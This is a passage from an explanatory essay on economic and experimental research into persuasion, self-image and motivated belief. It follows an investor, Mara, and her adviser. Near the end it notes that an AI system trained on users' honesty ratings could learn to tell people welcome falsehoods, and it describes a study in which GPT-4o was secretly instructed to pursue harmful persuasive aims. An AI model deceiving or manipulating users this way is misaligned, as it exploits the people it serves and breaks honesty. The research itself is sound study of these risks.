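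The broker can persuade each man to invest separately. She can tell Oscar that good funds always have high returns and bad ones have them 40 per cent of the time, which raises his belief that the fund is good to 62.5 per cent. Pat would believe the same message, but his belief would reach only 38 per cent and he wouldn't invest. To persuade him, she has to say that bad funds have high returns less than 40 per cent of the time. Oscar would reject that claim because it fits the data worse than his own view does, so no single message will make both men invest.

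A public message can even backfire. If Pat had started at 25 per cent, he would have invested without any persuasion. The message that persuades Oscar would have dissuaded Pat by making high returns seem too common to mean much.

This problem disappears in the example if the two men share either a prior or an existing interpretation. Private messages are valuable because people differ, and they differ a great deal in what they think of themselves and how they explain their past. An influencer also has to know a target's interpretation to know what will beat it. Mara has told very few people about the flat, but she might well mention it to an assistant she talks to every day. Whether tailored messages persuade people better is a separate question, which field experiments have tested.

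### Interpretations offered in advance

So far the influencer has spoken after the event, when he could fit his interpretation to what had happened. In *Tailored Stories*, Aina (2024) considers an influencer who has to speak beforehand, or who never learns what the target saw. He can offer several interpretations at once, and the target will adopt whichever best fits what she observes.

In Aina's main example, a politician tells a voter before an election that the voting system is fair, but also spreads a theory that it is rigged. The voter expects him to win fairly. The claim that voting is fair fits better if he wins, and the rigging theory fits better if he loses, so she concludes in either case that he is the rightful president. In another of Aina's examples, about beliefs about oneself, a student who thinks she is good at a subject may treat a high grade as strong evidence of ability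 but conclude very little from a low one.

Mara's adviser could do the same before she buys the fund. He might tell her that good judges' funds always rise in their first year, while bad judges' funds rise only one time in nine. On another occasion he might say that good judges buy what is out of favour, so their funds always fall at first, while bad judges' funds fall only one time in nine. Mara starts out 50 per cent sure that she is a good judge. If the fund rises, the first story has a fit of 0.56 and the second 0.44, so she adopts the first and becomes 90 per cent sure. If the fund falls, the fits are reversed, so she adopts the second story and also becomes 90 per cent sure that she is a good judge.

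Mara's belief rises from 0.5 to 0.9 whatever happens. The prosecutor could never do this to the judge, whose beliefs had to average 30 per cent across the possible results. Aina shows that with two possible states and two possible outcomes, someone with a prior of exactly 0.5 is fully persuadable, meaning that the influencer can bring her to any belief after either outcome. The further her prior is from 0.5, the less he can do, because each story must fit best only after the outcome he designed it for. People are therefore easiest to persuade on questions about themselves that they have not settled.

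The result assumes that Mara doesn't notice that the two stories can't both be true. Aina suggests that different people could spread them, which would make the contradiction harder to spot. An early interpretation can also be more credible than a late one. For example, a politician who complains of rigging only after losing sounds like a bad loser.

### An experiment with advisers and investors

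Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested whether people choose interpretations by how well they fit. They recruited participants online and paired advisers with investors. Each pair saw whether an invented company had succeeded or failed in each of the past ten years. Both participants knew that the company had changed its chief executive once during those years, and that its chance of success had stayed constant under each chief executive. Investors earned more for accurately estimating the chance of success under the current one. A third of the advisers earned more if their investor's estimate was high, a third if it was low, and a third if it was accurate. Investors knew this, but not which kind of adviser they had.

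The adviser's message gave the year of the change and the chance of success before and after it. Only the chance of success after the change affected anyone's pay, so the other two numbers served as an explanation. In one version, with 360 participants, the advisers knew the true numbers. In another, with a further 360, they knew only what the investors knew. Investors in the second version had no reason to think the adviser knew more than they did, and the message should have had no effect if everyone reasoned strategically.

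The messages shifted investors' estimates in both versions. When advisers knew the truth, investors' estimates were 5.1 percentage points higher with advisers who wanted high estimates than with advisers paid for accuracy, and 6.4 points lower with advisers who wanted low ones. When advisers knew no more than the investors, the shifts were 4.0 and 5.6 points. These effects are modest, but the advisers were amateurs who could send only three numbers.

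Advisers exaggerated the company's chances under the current chief executive, which they wanted to influence, and also misstated its chances under the previous one. Those who wanted a high estimate understated the earlier chances, and those who wanted a low estimate overstated them. In Barron and Fries's example, a company's chance of success really fell from 66 to 50 per cent after year 6, but an adviser could claim that it rose from 33 to 72 per cent after year 3. The false date moves some good years into the current chief executive's time, and the low first number makes the remaining early years fit the story. Someone doing the same to Mara would look for a turning point in her life after which her successes begin.

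In other rounds, investors chose between the adviser's message and one from a computer. The computer always gave the true chance of success under the current chief executive, but Barron and Fries varied how well its other two numbers fitted the company's record. When those numbers fitted well, investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human adviser. This is the study's best evidence that fit persuades people, because the claim that mattered stayed the same and only the explanation changed. Advisers who saw that the computer's message fitted well also made their own messages fit better and exaggerated less, as the model predicts.

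In the first of these rounds, the computer gave all three true numbers, but investors preferred the human's version 49 per cent of the time. Random guessing would produce about the same figure, so this is stronger evidence that investors could not recognise the truth than that advisers were skilled.

People also followed the rule much less strictly than the model assumes. In the model, investors always choose the message that fits better. Barron and Fries estimate that raising a message's fit by a tenth of the range from worst to best made investors only 3.2 percentage points more likely to choose it. The limit on belief change is therefore not guaranteed to hold for real people. If Mara sometimes accepts an interpretation that fits worse than her own, the adviser can occasionally push her belief past 0.625 by claiming too much.

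Barron and Fries tried three ways of protecting investors, each with 180 new participants and advisers who knew the true numbers. They told investors what their adviser stood to gain, asked investors to work out their own explanation before hearing the adviser's, or hid the company's record from the adviser so that he could not fit his story to it. None of these measures brought the average investor's estimate significantly closer to the truth. Without protection, investors with a biased adviser were wrong by about 15 points on average, and each measure changed this by less than one point.

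Telling investors about the adviser's incentives made them more sceptical. An adviser's lie added 9.3 points to an investor's error without this information and about 5.4 points with it. But around 30 per cent of the messages from biased advisers were true. Investors could not tell from the disclosure which ones these were, and they seem to have doubted them as well, which may have cancelled out the benefit.

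Fit alone explains the failure of the other two measures less well, because it implies that investors should be harder to persuade when they have a good explanation of their own or when their adviser can't see the record. But these advisers knew the true numbers, so investors had a sensible reason to listen to them however well the story fitted. Barron and Fries (2025) registered a follow-up, *Narrative Persuasion 3*, that removes this complication by using advisers who know no more than investors do. It tests disclosure, forming one's own view first, and an explicit warning about biased messages.

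### What the model leaves out

The target in this model is naive in that she doesn't consider what the influencer stands to gain, or that he wrote his interpretation after seeing the events. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that their main results still hold if she demands a better fit to the events from people with an interest in her decision, although she then learns less from the honest ones.

In the model, Mara also can't come up with new interpretations once the influencer has spoken. This assumption is doubtful for self-narratives, since people in the choice-blindness experiments produced reasons for switched answers within seconds. She also remembers the events perfectly, whereas a real adviser could affect which trades she recalls. If she forgot the bad ones, her past would seem to support his account before he had interpreted anything.

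People also look for more in an explanation than how well it fits the data. In their overview of this research, Barron and Fries describe an experiment by Ambuehl and Thysen in which people chose between competing causal explanations for a set of data. About 40 per cent of the students used the data to rule out explanations that didn't match, and a markedly lower share of the general public did. Others chose the explanation that promised the highest payoff.

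A newer experiment by Barron and Fries, *Narratives and the act of choosing*, comes closer to self-narrative. Participants explained a company's record, predicted its future, and then heard a rival explanation. Some had chosen to take a stake in its success or failure, while others had been assigned a stake or had none. People were sceptical of explanations that contradicted their past choices, but less so when the explanation fit the company's record very well. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, it makes no difference whether the target chose her position or someone gave it to her.

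Above all, the model assumes that people don't care what they believe about themselves. The adviser can raise Mara's belief in her judgement from 0.5 to 0.625, but by the same formula a rival could lower it to 0.375 by suggesting that a poor judge would certainly have sold that spring, while a good judge would only probably have done so. Both interpretations fit her past equally well, so the model treats them as equally persuasive. But Mara likes to think of herself as a good judge, and would probably find the adviser's interpretation much easier to accept.

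## Persuasion of people who want to think well of themselves

Mara enjoys believing that she is a good judge of investments, whether or not the belief earns her money. In a second family of economic models, this enjoyment, called self-image utility, is part of what a target gets from a choice. An influencer can then affect Mara's decision by changing what it would reveal about her, even if she learns nothing new about the fund.

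### Choices as news about oneself

People sometimes choose an action because it would be good news about them. *Self-signaling and self-control* (Prelec and Bodner, 2003) describes a 1984 experiment by Quattrone and Tversky in which participants held a hand in cold water until they could no longer stand the pain. They then heard a supposedly scientific lecture about an inborn heart condition that shortens life and affects tolerance of cold after exercise. Half were told that a bad heart increased tolerance, and half that it reduced it. They repeated the test after a minute on a treadmill, and the vast majority changed in the direction that suggested a healthy heart. Changing their test result could not have improved anyone's heart, and most participants were unaware of having tried to influence it.

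Prelec and Bodner call this self-signalling. They model it by adding a term to the value of a choice:

total utility = outcome utility + λ × (self-image after the choice − self-image before it)

Outcome utility covers the ordinary consequences, and λ is the weight a person gives to good or bad news about herself. The model only makes sense if she doesn't fully know her own character, since otherwise her choices could not surprise her. Prelec and Bodner assume that her character influences her choices, but that she can't discover it beforehand by introspection. They also point out that a small act can reveal as much as a large one. A man who takes a dollar from a collection plate when nobody is looking learns that he is a thief, just as he would if he took all the money.

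The adviser's compliment fits this model well. Suppose Mara thinks there is a 0.5 chance that she is independent-minded, and he convinces her that independent-minded people always buy this fund while other people buy it one time in four. Buying would raise her estimate to 0.8 and refusing would lower it to zero, which gives her a reason to buy that is unrelated to the fund's returns.

However, Prelec and Bodner's basic model assumes that people allow for their own wish for good news. Someone who gives 25 cents to feel generous should realise that a selfish person who wanted the same feeling would also have given 25 cents, so the gift isn't evidence of generosity. Likewise, if Mara saw that anyone who wanted to feel independent would buy the fund, buying it would leave her belief at 0.5. The compliment works only if she doesn't make this correction. Prelec and Bodner concede that their assumption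 may not be psychologically accurate, and the participants in the cold-water experiment don't seem to have corrected for a motive they hadn't noticed. Praising Mara for not needing approval may be especially effective because it draws her attention away from the motive she would have to correct for.

### Excuses that protect a self-image

A self-image can also stop people from doing what they want. Bénabou, Falk and Tirole (2019), in *Narratives, Imperatives, and Moral Reasoning*, model a person deciding whether to do something that costs her money or effort but benefits others. Her payoff is:

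(v × e − c ÷ β) × a + μ × v̂(a)

Here a is 1 if she does the right thing and 0 if she doesn't. The benefit to others is e, and v is how much she cares about it. The cost to her is c, which the model divides by her self-control β (at most 1) because temptation makes the cost feel larger. The term v̂(a) is how caring her choice makes her appear, to other people or to herself when she looks back, and μ is how much that appearance matters to her.

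For example, suppose the adviser's fund owns shares in a coal company, and a more expensive fund doesn't. Mara likes to think that she wouldn't profit from harming people. Let v be 1 if she cares about this and 0 if she doesn't, with equal chances, and let c ÷ β be 0.6 and μ be 0.4. She thinks that avoiding the coal fund would do 0.5 units of good. If she cares, the expensive fund gives her 0.5 − 0.6 for the act itself and 0.4 for the self-image, a total of 0.3. The coal fund gives her zero, because choosing it would show that she doesn't care. So she chooses the expensive fund, although its cost outweighs the good she thinks it does.

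The adviser then says that if she doesn't buy the coal shares, somebody else will. If her estimate of the good she would do falls to 0.3 as a result, even a caring person would buy the coal fund. Buying it no longer reveals anything about her, so her opinion of herself stays at 0.5, which is worth 0.2 to her. The expensive fund would now be worth only 0.1. She can therefore act selfishly without thinking less of herself. Bénabou and colleagues call such an argument an exculpatory or absolving narrative, and the opposite kind, such as "what if everyone did this?", a responsibilizing narrative.

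In general, a caring person does the right thing only if the good it does exceeds a threshold:

e* = (c ÷ β − μ × (v for a caring person − average v)) ÷ v for a caring person

In Mara's case this is 0.4, and the adviser's excuse works because it moves her estimate across the threshold. He could also have told her that the victims deserved what happened to them, or that she owed it to her family to earn more. Bénabou and colleagues list both kinds of excuse, along with denying responsibility and playing down the harm.

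Whether the excuse works also depends on what Mara expects decent people to do. With an estimate of 0.3, the model allows a second outcome in which caring people still buy the expensive fund. Buying the coal fund would then still mark her as uncaring, so she wouldn't buy it. Bénabou and colleagues set this outcome aside because it would leave both caring and uncaring people worse off. In practice, an influencer might have to persuade the target both that the harm is small and that good people accept the excuse.

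Praise can have the same effect as an excuse. If Mara starts out 90 per cent sure that she is a caring person, she has less to prove, so the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.56 and she buys the coal fund even if she thinks avoiding it would do 0.5 units of good. Bénabou and colleagues cite an experiment by Sachdeva and others in which people gave less to charity after writing a story about themselves with positive traits, and more after writing one with negative traits. A charity that tells past donors they are people who never look away may therefore lose some donations.

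They also cite evidence that self-image matters even when nobody else is judging. In an experiment by Falk, participants could earn money by giving another person a real electric shock. Those who saw their own face in a mirror or on live video were about 25 per cent less likely to give the shock. In other studies, many people preferred not to find out whether their choices would harm anyone. The adviser might therefore not need an excuse if he could avoid mentioning the coal.

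An excuse can work without being true, as long as the target sees some truth in it. Bénabou and colleagues mention a study by Barrera and others in which false claims in a compelling narrative influenced voting intentions more than the facts did, and correcting the claims did not undo the effect. They also argue that a narrative can persuade people no matter who tells it, while a bare moral command works only on people who trust the person giving it. The 2020 version of their *Narratives, Imperatives, and Moral Persuasion* analyses how such arguments spread from person to person. Someone who has acted selfishly has a reason to repeat the excuse, since it makes him look better.

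In *The differential effect of narratives on prosocial behavior*, Hillenbrand and Verrina (2018) tested such arguments by asking people to divide 10 euros between themselves and a stranger. An online questionnaire had already measured how much each participant cared about other people's payoffs. One group saw two earlier participants' reasons for keeping everything, another saw two reasons for splitting equally, and a third saw none. All three groups saw the same chart of how much people usually give, so the reasons could not change their beliefs about what was normal.

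Reasons to share made participants give more, especially the more selfish ones. Excuses made generous participants give less, as Hillenbrand and Verrina had expected, but made selfish participants give more. Their theory had ruled out opposite reactions to the same argument, and in Bénabou and colleagues' model an excuse can only reduce giving. Hillenbrand and Verrina suggest that participants compared themselves with the person who had written the excuse, and that selfish people gave a little extra to feel superior to him. If they are right, it matters who offers an excuse. Mara might refuse the coal fund because she doesn't want to be like an adviser who would make excuses for it.

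### Beliefs people want to hold

In the models so far, people protect their self-image through what they do. They can also protect it by believing what they like. Augias and Barreto (2022), in *Persuading a Wishful Thinker*, assume that the target knows, at some level, what Bayes' rule would have her conclude, but can choose a more pleasant belief at a psychological cost. The cost grows as the chosen belief moves away from the Bayesian one. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and divide it by ρ, the strength of her wishful thinking. The belief that gives her the best balance of pleasure and cost, for a given action, is:

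distorted belief in a state ∝ Bayesian belief in that state × exp(ρu)

Here u is her payoff in that state, and ∝ means the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. If ρ is zero, she follows Bayes' rule, and as ρ grows, she becomes certain of whichever state she would like best.

In Augias and Barreto's paper, u is a material payoff that the target looks forward to, such as a profit. They mention the wish to hold a particular identity as a separate motive, so applying the formula to Mara's self-image is an adaptation. Let u be 1 if she is a good judge of investments and 0 if she isn't, and let ρ be 1. Suppose the evidence supports a belief of only 0.3 that she is a good judge. The formula gives that possibility a weight of 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815 and the alternative 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so her distorted belief is 0.815 ÷ 1.515, or 0.54. If she buys the fund whenever her belief is above 0.5, she buys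 it, although she wouldn't have if she had believed only what the evidence supported. With this distortion, she buys whenever the evidence supports a belief of at least 0.27.

With ρ at 1, the wish multiplies the odds that Mara is a good judge by 2.7 whatever the evidence, so it doesn't make her ignore bad news. In the example of the flat, without the wish, an admirer could raise her belief from 0.5 to 0.625 and a critic could lower it to 0.375. With the wish, she would start from 0.73, and the admirer would raise her belief to 0.82 while the critic would lower it to 0.62. The critic has about as much effect as the admirer, but she still thinks well of her judgement after the criticism. The formula can explain why people's opinions of themselves are too high, but not why they might trust praise more than criticism.

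In Augias and Barreto's applications, unlike in the calculations above, a person's pleasure usually depends on what she does, since only people who invest can look forward to a profit. Suppose a good fund earns Mara 1, a bad fund loses her 1, and staying out earns nothing. The evidence gives the fund a 0.3 chance of being good. If she stays out, she has no reason to distort this belief. If she buys, the formula raises it to 0.76. She chooses the action and the belief together, and she prefers buying with the raised belief to staying out with the accurate one. An investor who followed Bayes' rule would buy only if the evidence supported a belief of at least 0.5, but for Mara 0.27 is enough.

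This makes investors much easier for a broker to persuade. Suppose that 100 investors each consider a different fund, and 20 of the funds are good. The broker can design an honest but imprecise test of the funds, like the prosecutor's investigation. He could get at most 40 Bayesian investors to buy, and 20 of them would lose money. He could get 74 investors like Mara to buy, and 54 of them would lose money. Augias and Barreto prove more generally, for funds with a continuous range of returns, that a broker is always more effective with a wishful investor than with a Bayesian one.

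Wishful thinking can also make persuasion harder. In Augias and Barreto's health example, an agency wants people to take a costly preventive treatment. The best outcome for anyone is to skip the treatment and be at low risk, so wishful people play down the risk. In one numerical case, the risk of infection is either 10 or 90 per cent and the treatment prevents 80 per cent of infections. With the costs they assume, a Bayesian would take the treatment once the chance of being at high risk reached 27 per cent, but a wishful person would wait until it reached 69 per cent. If the treatment worked perfectly, the wishful person's threshold would fall to 47 per cent, because anyone who took it would be safe whatever their risk and have no reason to distort their beliefs.

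When someone chooses between two actions, wishful thinking favours the one with both the higher best-case payoff and the wider gap between its good and bad outcomes. If one action has the higher best-case payoff and the other has the wider gap, strongly wishful people lean towards the first and mildly wishful people towards the second. This may be why it is easier to persuade someone to place a bet than to get vaccinated. Mara's self-image could make it easier for the adviser to sell her an exciting fund, but harder for him to persuade her to buy an index fund if that were his honest advice, because an index fund gives her little chance to prove her judgement.

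### Telling people what they want to believe

In Augias and Barreto's model, the influencer knows how wishful the target is. Thaler (2023), in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, tested whether ordinary people act on such knowledge. He recruited American social media users and gave some of them the correct answers to political questions, such as whether immigrants commit more crime than citizens. These senders chose to send another participant either the true answer or a false one. The receivers then rated how likely the message was to be true. Thaler paid some senders according to this rating and the others regardless of it.

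Paying senders for being rated truthful increased the share of false messages by 7.3 percentage points, or about a third. These senders were also 7.1 points more likely to lie when the false answer suited the receiver's party than when the true answer did, even among receivers who had started with the same belief. Senders whose pay didn't depend on the rating showed no such pattern, presumably because they had no reason to care whether the receiver believed them.

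In a second experiment, receivers first rated two messages from a computer, one true and one false. Each sender then picked one of the two, and the paid senders' earnings depended on how the receiver had rated it. This ruled out senders' attempts to anticipate receivers' suspicions about them as an explanation. Among paid senders, the gap between suitable and unsuitable lies was 14.5 points. On political questions, most senders were willing to pay to learn a receiver's party, and they used the information to send more false messages.

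Receivers rated paid and unpaid senders about the same, so they did not notice that the payments had made senders less honest. Senders correctly expected receivers to favour messages that suited their own party, but overestimated how much. In Thaler's model, a sender who wants to seem truthful may lie because receivers who distrust unwelcome truths can give a welcome lie a better rating. If receivers judged messages without bias, the sender could seem truthful by telling the truth.

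Thaler studied political beliefs, not beliefs about oneself. But even without any intent to flatter, the same incentive would apply to Mara's adviser if she rated him after each meeting, and it could apply to an AI system whose developer trained it on users' ratings of its honesty.

### Learning how someone responds to evidence

An influencer who doesn't know a target's bias may be able to learn it from her choices. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, study this problem for senders such as AI platforms and automated warning systems. In their main example, an online marketplace warns merchants about possible fraud and sees whether they ship the order anyway. Their target doesn't give evidence its full weight:

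distorted belief = (1 − α) × prior + α × Bayesian belief

If α is 1, she follows Bayes' rule, and if it is close to zero, she hardly reacts to evidence. The influencer doesn't know α, but he can try evidence of different strengths and observe what she does. In one example, the target's prior is 0.25, she acts if her belief reaches 0.6, and α is 0.7. She will act only on evidence strong enough to raise a Bayesian's belief to 0.75. The influencer wants to find this point because weaker evidence fails completely, and with stronger evidence he can't send the persuasive message as often.

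If the influencer searched for α by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, many of his attempts would be too weak to make the target act. Pan and colleagues' method instead starts with evidence strong enough for any plausible α and weakens it in small steps until the target stops acting. It then repeats this with much smaller steps within the range that remains. The total loss, compared with an influencer who knew α from the start, grows in proportion to log log T, where T is the number of interactions. Between a thousand and a million interactions, log log T rises only from about 1.9 to 2.6. Pan and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general.

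They also prove that persuasion leaves this target at least as well off, on average, as no persuasion. Her belief always lies between her prior and the Bayesian belief. If evidence she only partly believes changes her mind, it would support the change even more if she fully believed it. So she never acts on evidence that is too weak, though she may miss good opportunities.

For this guarantee to hold, the influencer must commit in advance to a rule for which message he will send in each state, and then follow it honestly. The target must know the rule, share the correct prior, and underreact to evidence in exactly the way the formula describes. The main result on learning also assumes that the influencer knows the prior and both parties' payoffs, and that α never changes.

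The guarantee does not extend to wishful thinkers, whose beliefs can shift further than the evidence justifies. Without the broker's test, none of the 100 wishful investors would have bought. After it, 20 made money and 54 lost money, so persuasion left them worse off on average. The broker was as honest about his test as Pan and colleagues' influencer has to be, so the difference comes from the direction of the bias.

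A target can be better or worse off when the influencer knows her bias. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, the target discounts evidence so heavily that an influencer who thinks she follows Bayes' rule never changes her mind. An influencer who knows her bias gives her stronger evidence, which benefits her. If she discounts evidence a little less, knowing her bias lets the influencer persuade her with weaker evidence than he would otherwise have used, and she is worse off.

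### Motives the modeller has to write in

These models can represent motives that a target would deny. Mara could sincerely say that she doesn't care about seeming independent, and Prelec and Bodner's equation could still include the value she gets from seeming independent. But someone first has to decide that Mara wants to be independent, rather than rich or liked, and then choose a value for μ, λ or ρ.

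Recent work with language models still does this by hand. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) has a language model play a biased target in a persuasion game. The prompt for motivated reasoning tells the model to work out the Bayesian belief first and then shift towards a given reference belief, and a parameter sets the strength of the bias. A simulated target that follows these instructions shows how a motive would affect persuasion, but it can't show that a real person has the motive.

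Choices alone may not settle this either. Augias and Barreto point out that a wishful target behaves exactly like a Bayesian whose payoffs are exp(ρu) instead of u. Mara's adviser might see her buy risky funds for years and still not know whether she deceives herself about the odds or enjoys taking risks. He could sell her the same fund in either case, but if she deceives herself, he would be profiting from her mistake rather than giving her what she wants.

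The models don't determine when such influence is wrong. Bénabou and colleagues write that their main analysis concerns whether a narrative works, and that whether the narrative is true matters for moral conclusions. If another investor really would buy the coal shares in Mara's place, the adviser has told her something relevant to her decision, but if he made it up, he has deceived her. In both cases her estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and she buys the fund.

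## Whether a system can infer motives a person does not report

An AI system with a complete record of Mara's choices and conversations may have more evidence than her adviser about whether she misjudges the odds or enjoys the risk. But a mathematical result shows that a longer record would not settle the question by itself. The system may still be able to influence her without settling it.

### What behaviour leaves open

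Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, analyse a system that watches a person act and tries to work out what the person wants. They divide the explanation of behaviour into two parts. A reward function, R, gives the value the person places on each action in each situation. A planner, p, is the decision rule that turns those values into actions, and it includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. Together they must produce the behaviour, π:

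p(R) = π

The system is given a person's behaviour, π, and has to infer both their goals, R, and the planner, p, that turns those goals into behaviour, so it has one equation, p(R) = π, with two unknowns. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any set of goals, some planner produces that behaviour from those goals.

Armstrong and Mindermann also construct three extreme pairs of planner and reward function that fit whatever a person does. Suppose Mara buys a fund whenever the seller compliments her judgement, and otherwise declines. She might have no goals, with a reward function R that is zero everywhere and a planner that produces this behaviour regardless of R. She might be perfectly rational, with a planner that always takes the most rewarding action and an R that gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. Or she might be perfectly self-defeating, with a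 planner that always takes the least rewarding action and an R that gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. All three pairs predict the same purchases. Watching her for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system can already predict everything she will do.

Choosing the simplest theory, as scientists usually do when several fit the facts equally well, favours the wrong pairs here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits Mara's behaviour contains enough information to reproduce that behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than a description of it. Each of the three extreme pairs consists of such a description and a few short instructions, so all three are close to the minimum complexity.

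A realistic pair of goals and planner would probably be longer, since it would also have to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it applies. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Simplicity also can't distinguish a realistic pair from its exact opposite, because reversing the sign of both the goals and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program.

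Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that realistic pairs are longer. A program's length also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the realistic pair was very short, but they would already need to know which pair was realistic.

The three extreme pairs are implausible, but the same difficulty affects plausible explanations. Mara may want recognition enough to accept a slightly worse fund for it, or she may want only good returns and overrate the fund because of the compliment. Both accounts predict that she will buy after a compliment. A friend would warn her if they thought the compliment had misled her, but might leave her alone if they thought she was knowingly accepting a worse fund for recognition.

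*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the result by one of its authors, makes a comparison with physics. A theory that invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts would be silly but harmless, because an engineer would get the same answers from either theory. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make the same predictions, but an AI system that tried to satisfy those preferences would act very differently depending on which account it used. In an example from a comment on the post, a system might infer that someone drinks coffee by mistake and would rather stop. It might also infer that people want heroin, since they would seek more of it after trying it, and that they avoid it by mistake.

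The problem also arises in detecting manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a system may be manipulating a person when it pushes them into situations where their actions serve their own goals very poorly. Somebody would have to know Mara's goals before applying this test to her adviser.

### Adding assumptions, or doing without motives

People infer each other's motives every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is consistent with the result, because people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, because they include beliefs about what counts as behaving rationally. Researchers can build similar assumptions into a system. The usual one is that people tend to choose what is better for them but make random errors. If people make the same error repeatedly, the system wrongly concludes that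 they wanted the outcome. Evans and colleagues instead assumed particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and estimated people's preferences and biases together.

Such assumptions can greatly narrow the possible explanations, but people differ in which ones they make. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Asking Mara about her motives would not avoid the problem, because her answer is also behaviour, and to interpret it the system needs an assumption about when people describe themselves accurately. The order of the questions can also change how people assess their own values.

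An influencer has an easier task than someone who wants to help Mara, because he only needs to predict what she will do after each message he could send. Armstrong and Mindermann's result does not rule this out, since the system in their proof predicts people perfectly and still can't determine what they want. The influencer in Pan and colleagues' model never had to find out why the target discounted what he told her. A developer who trained a sales assistant on completed purchases would not need a theory of the buyers' motives either.

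Guesses about motives can still improve predictions. A real influencer has seen only a little of what Mara does and may want to know how she would react to something new. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a description of someone's goals is usually much shorter than a description of their behaviour, and carries over better to new situations. An adviser who thought Mara wanted recognition might guess that she would accept an invitation to speak to his other clients, which he could not learn from her past purchases alone. His guess about her motive only has to predict well, so it would still be useful to him if she accepted because she was lonely.

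The claim that AI could know people better than they know themselves could mean that a system predicts Mara's choices better than she can, which researchers could test by comparing its forecasts with hers. It could also mean that the system has discovered what she really wants while she remains mistaken. However much data the system had, this second claim would depend partly on an assumption about which of her choices were mistakes. If an assistant told Mara that she had really bought the fund out of vanity, she could reasonably ask what assumptions about her led to that conclusion.

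### What software can infer from text

The manuals that psychologists use to find implicit motives in stories people write about pictures supply one such set of assumptions. In *Automatic implicit motive codings are at least as accurate as humans'*, Nilsson and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 85,028 sentences to apply these manuals. Each model estimates the probability that a sentence expresses achievement, affiliation or power, and software combines these estimates into a score for the writer.

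The models' scores for stories they had not trained on agreed with those of human coders at 0.85 for achievement, 0.87 for power and 0.89 for affiliation, where 1 is perfect agreement. Human coders in earlier studies had agreed with one another at about 0.81, 0.75 and 0.82, according to the *Supplemental Material for Automatic Implicit Motives Codings*. Nilsson and colleagues gave three new coders the sentences on which the models and the original coders strongly disagreed, and the new coders agreed with the models 85 per cent of the time.

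The models are less reliable on small amounts of text. Their agreement with human coders on single sentences is 0.65 to 0.74, according to the supplement, so some errors evidently cancel out across a person's stories. Agreement also depends on the picture. In one version of the models, agreement on achievement was 0.86 for stories about a scene of applause but only 0.19 for stories about a couple by a river, perhaps because few people write about achievement when they see the couple.

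*Comparing automated Implicit Motive models* (2026), a blog post by a researcher who helped build a rival system, tested three automatic coders on 1,358 sentences from the manual used to train human coders. Trainees have to reach an agreement of more than 0.85 before they can score research material. Nilsson and colleagues' models correlated with the manual's answers at 0.60 to 0.71, similar to the supplement's figures for single sentences, and the rival system at 0.77 to 0.86. The third coder's correlations were 0.59 to 0.64, although its developers had reported in *Automatically Coding Implicit Motives in Picture Story Exercises* that it was about as accurate as experts.

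In one test sentence, two people laugh about the time one of them pushed the other through the ice while skating. The manual counts this as both power and affiliation. The rival system found both motives, the third coder found only power, and Nilsson and colleagues' models found neither, though they gave affiliation a probability of 48 per cent. *Motivational Computing* (2026), by the rival system's developers, reports that the system handles idioms, metaphors and implicit meanings poorly, and advises researchers to keep checking its scores by hand.

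All these figures measure how well software applies a manual, not whether the manual identifies people's real motives, so the old dispute about whether picture stories are a reliable measure applies to the software too. The main change is in speed. Nilsson and colleagues estimate that their models reduce coding time by more than 99 per cent, which would let an influencer score everything Mara has ever posted. However, scores from posts may not mean the same as scores from picture stories.

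*Who We Are, Where We Are* (Soni, Nilsson and colleagues, 2026) applied the motive models to social media posts in a study of mental health. The data covered 343 posts by 30 people, and readers had rated the writer's well-being in some of the posts. The study combined the three motives with 16 other measures that software had inferred from the text, including depression, resilience and satisfaction with life. Predictions based on all 19 correlated at 0.63 with the readers' ratings. That correlation does not show how much the motives contributed, and the readers may have misjudged how the writers felt.

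In one analysis, a higher affiliation score went with lower predicted well-being. Soni and colleagues suggest that people who write a lot about closeness may be missing it. This explanation is plausible, but a high score alone doesn't show whether a person is lonely or sociable. The researchers also warn that using such inferences without consent, or relying on them too heavily, could lead to misdiagnosis and stigma.

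Other systems estimate personality from conversation. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Peters and colleagues in which GPT-4 interviewed people about themselves. Its estimates of their personality correlated with standard measures at up to 0.443, so they accounted for at most a fifth of the differences between people. The survey also reports that language models' assessments can change over time and lean towards socially desirable answers.

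Psychologists usually measure personality and values with questionnaires, which record what people say about themselves. A system that predicted Mara's answers perfectly would capture her self-narrative, which would help it flatter her, but it might have no information about what that narrative leaves out. Human observers can also infer such self-descriptions quickly. In *Motive Perception at First Impressions*, thirty people watched recordings of strangers in a short, casual conversation and judged their need for achievement, affiliation and power. For all three motives, the judgements were related to the strangers' self-reports.

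### How well models predict a change of belief

An influencer who doesn't care about motives needs accurate predictions of how people will respond. Shen and colleagues tested such predictions on their conversations between people and GPT-4o. They assigned each participant to one of six conditions. The model had no hidden aim in two conditions, secret instructions to pursue a harmful aim in two, and secret instructions to pursue a beneficial aim in two. It received a profile of the participant in one condition of each pair.

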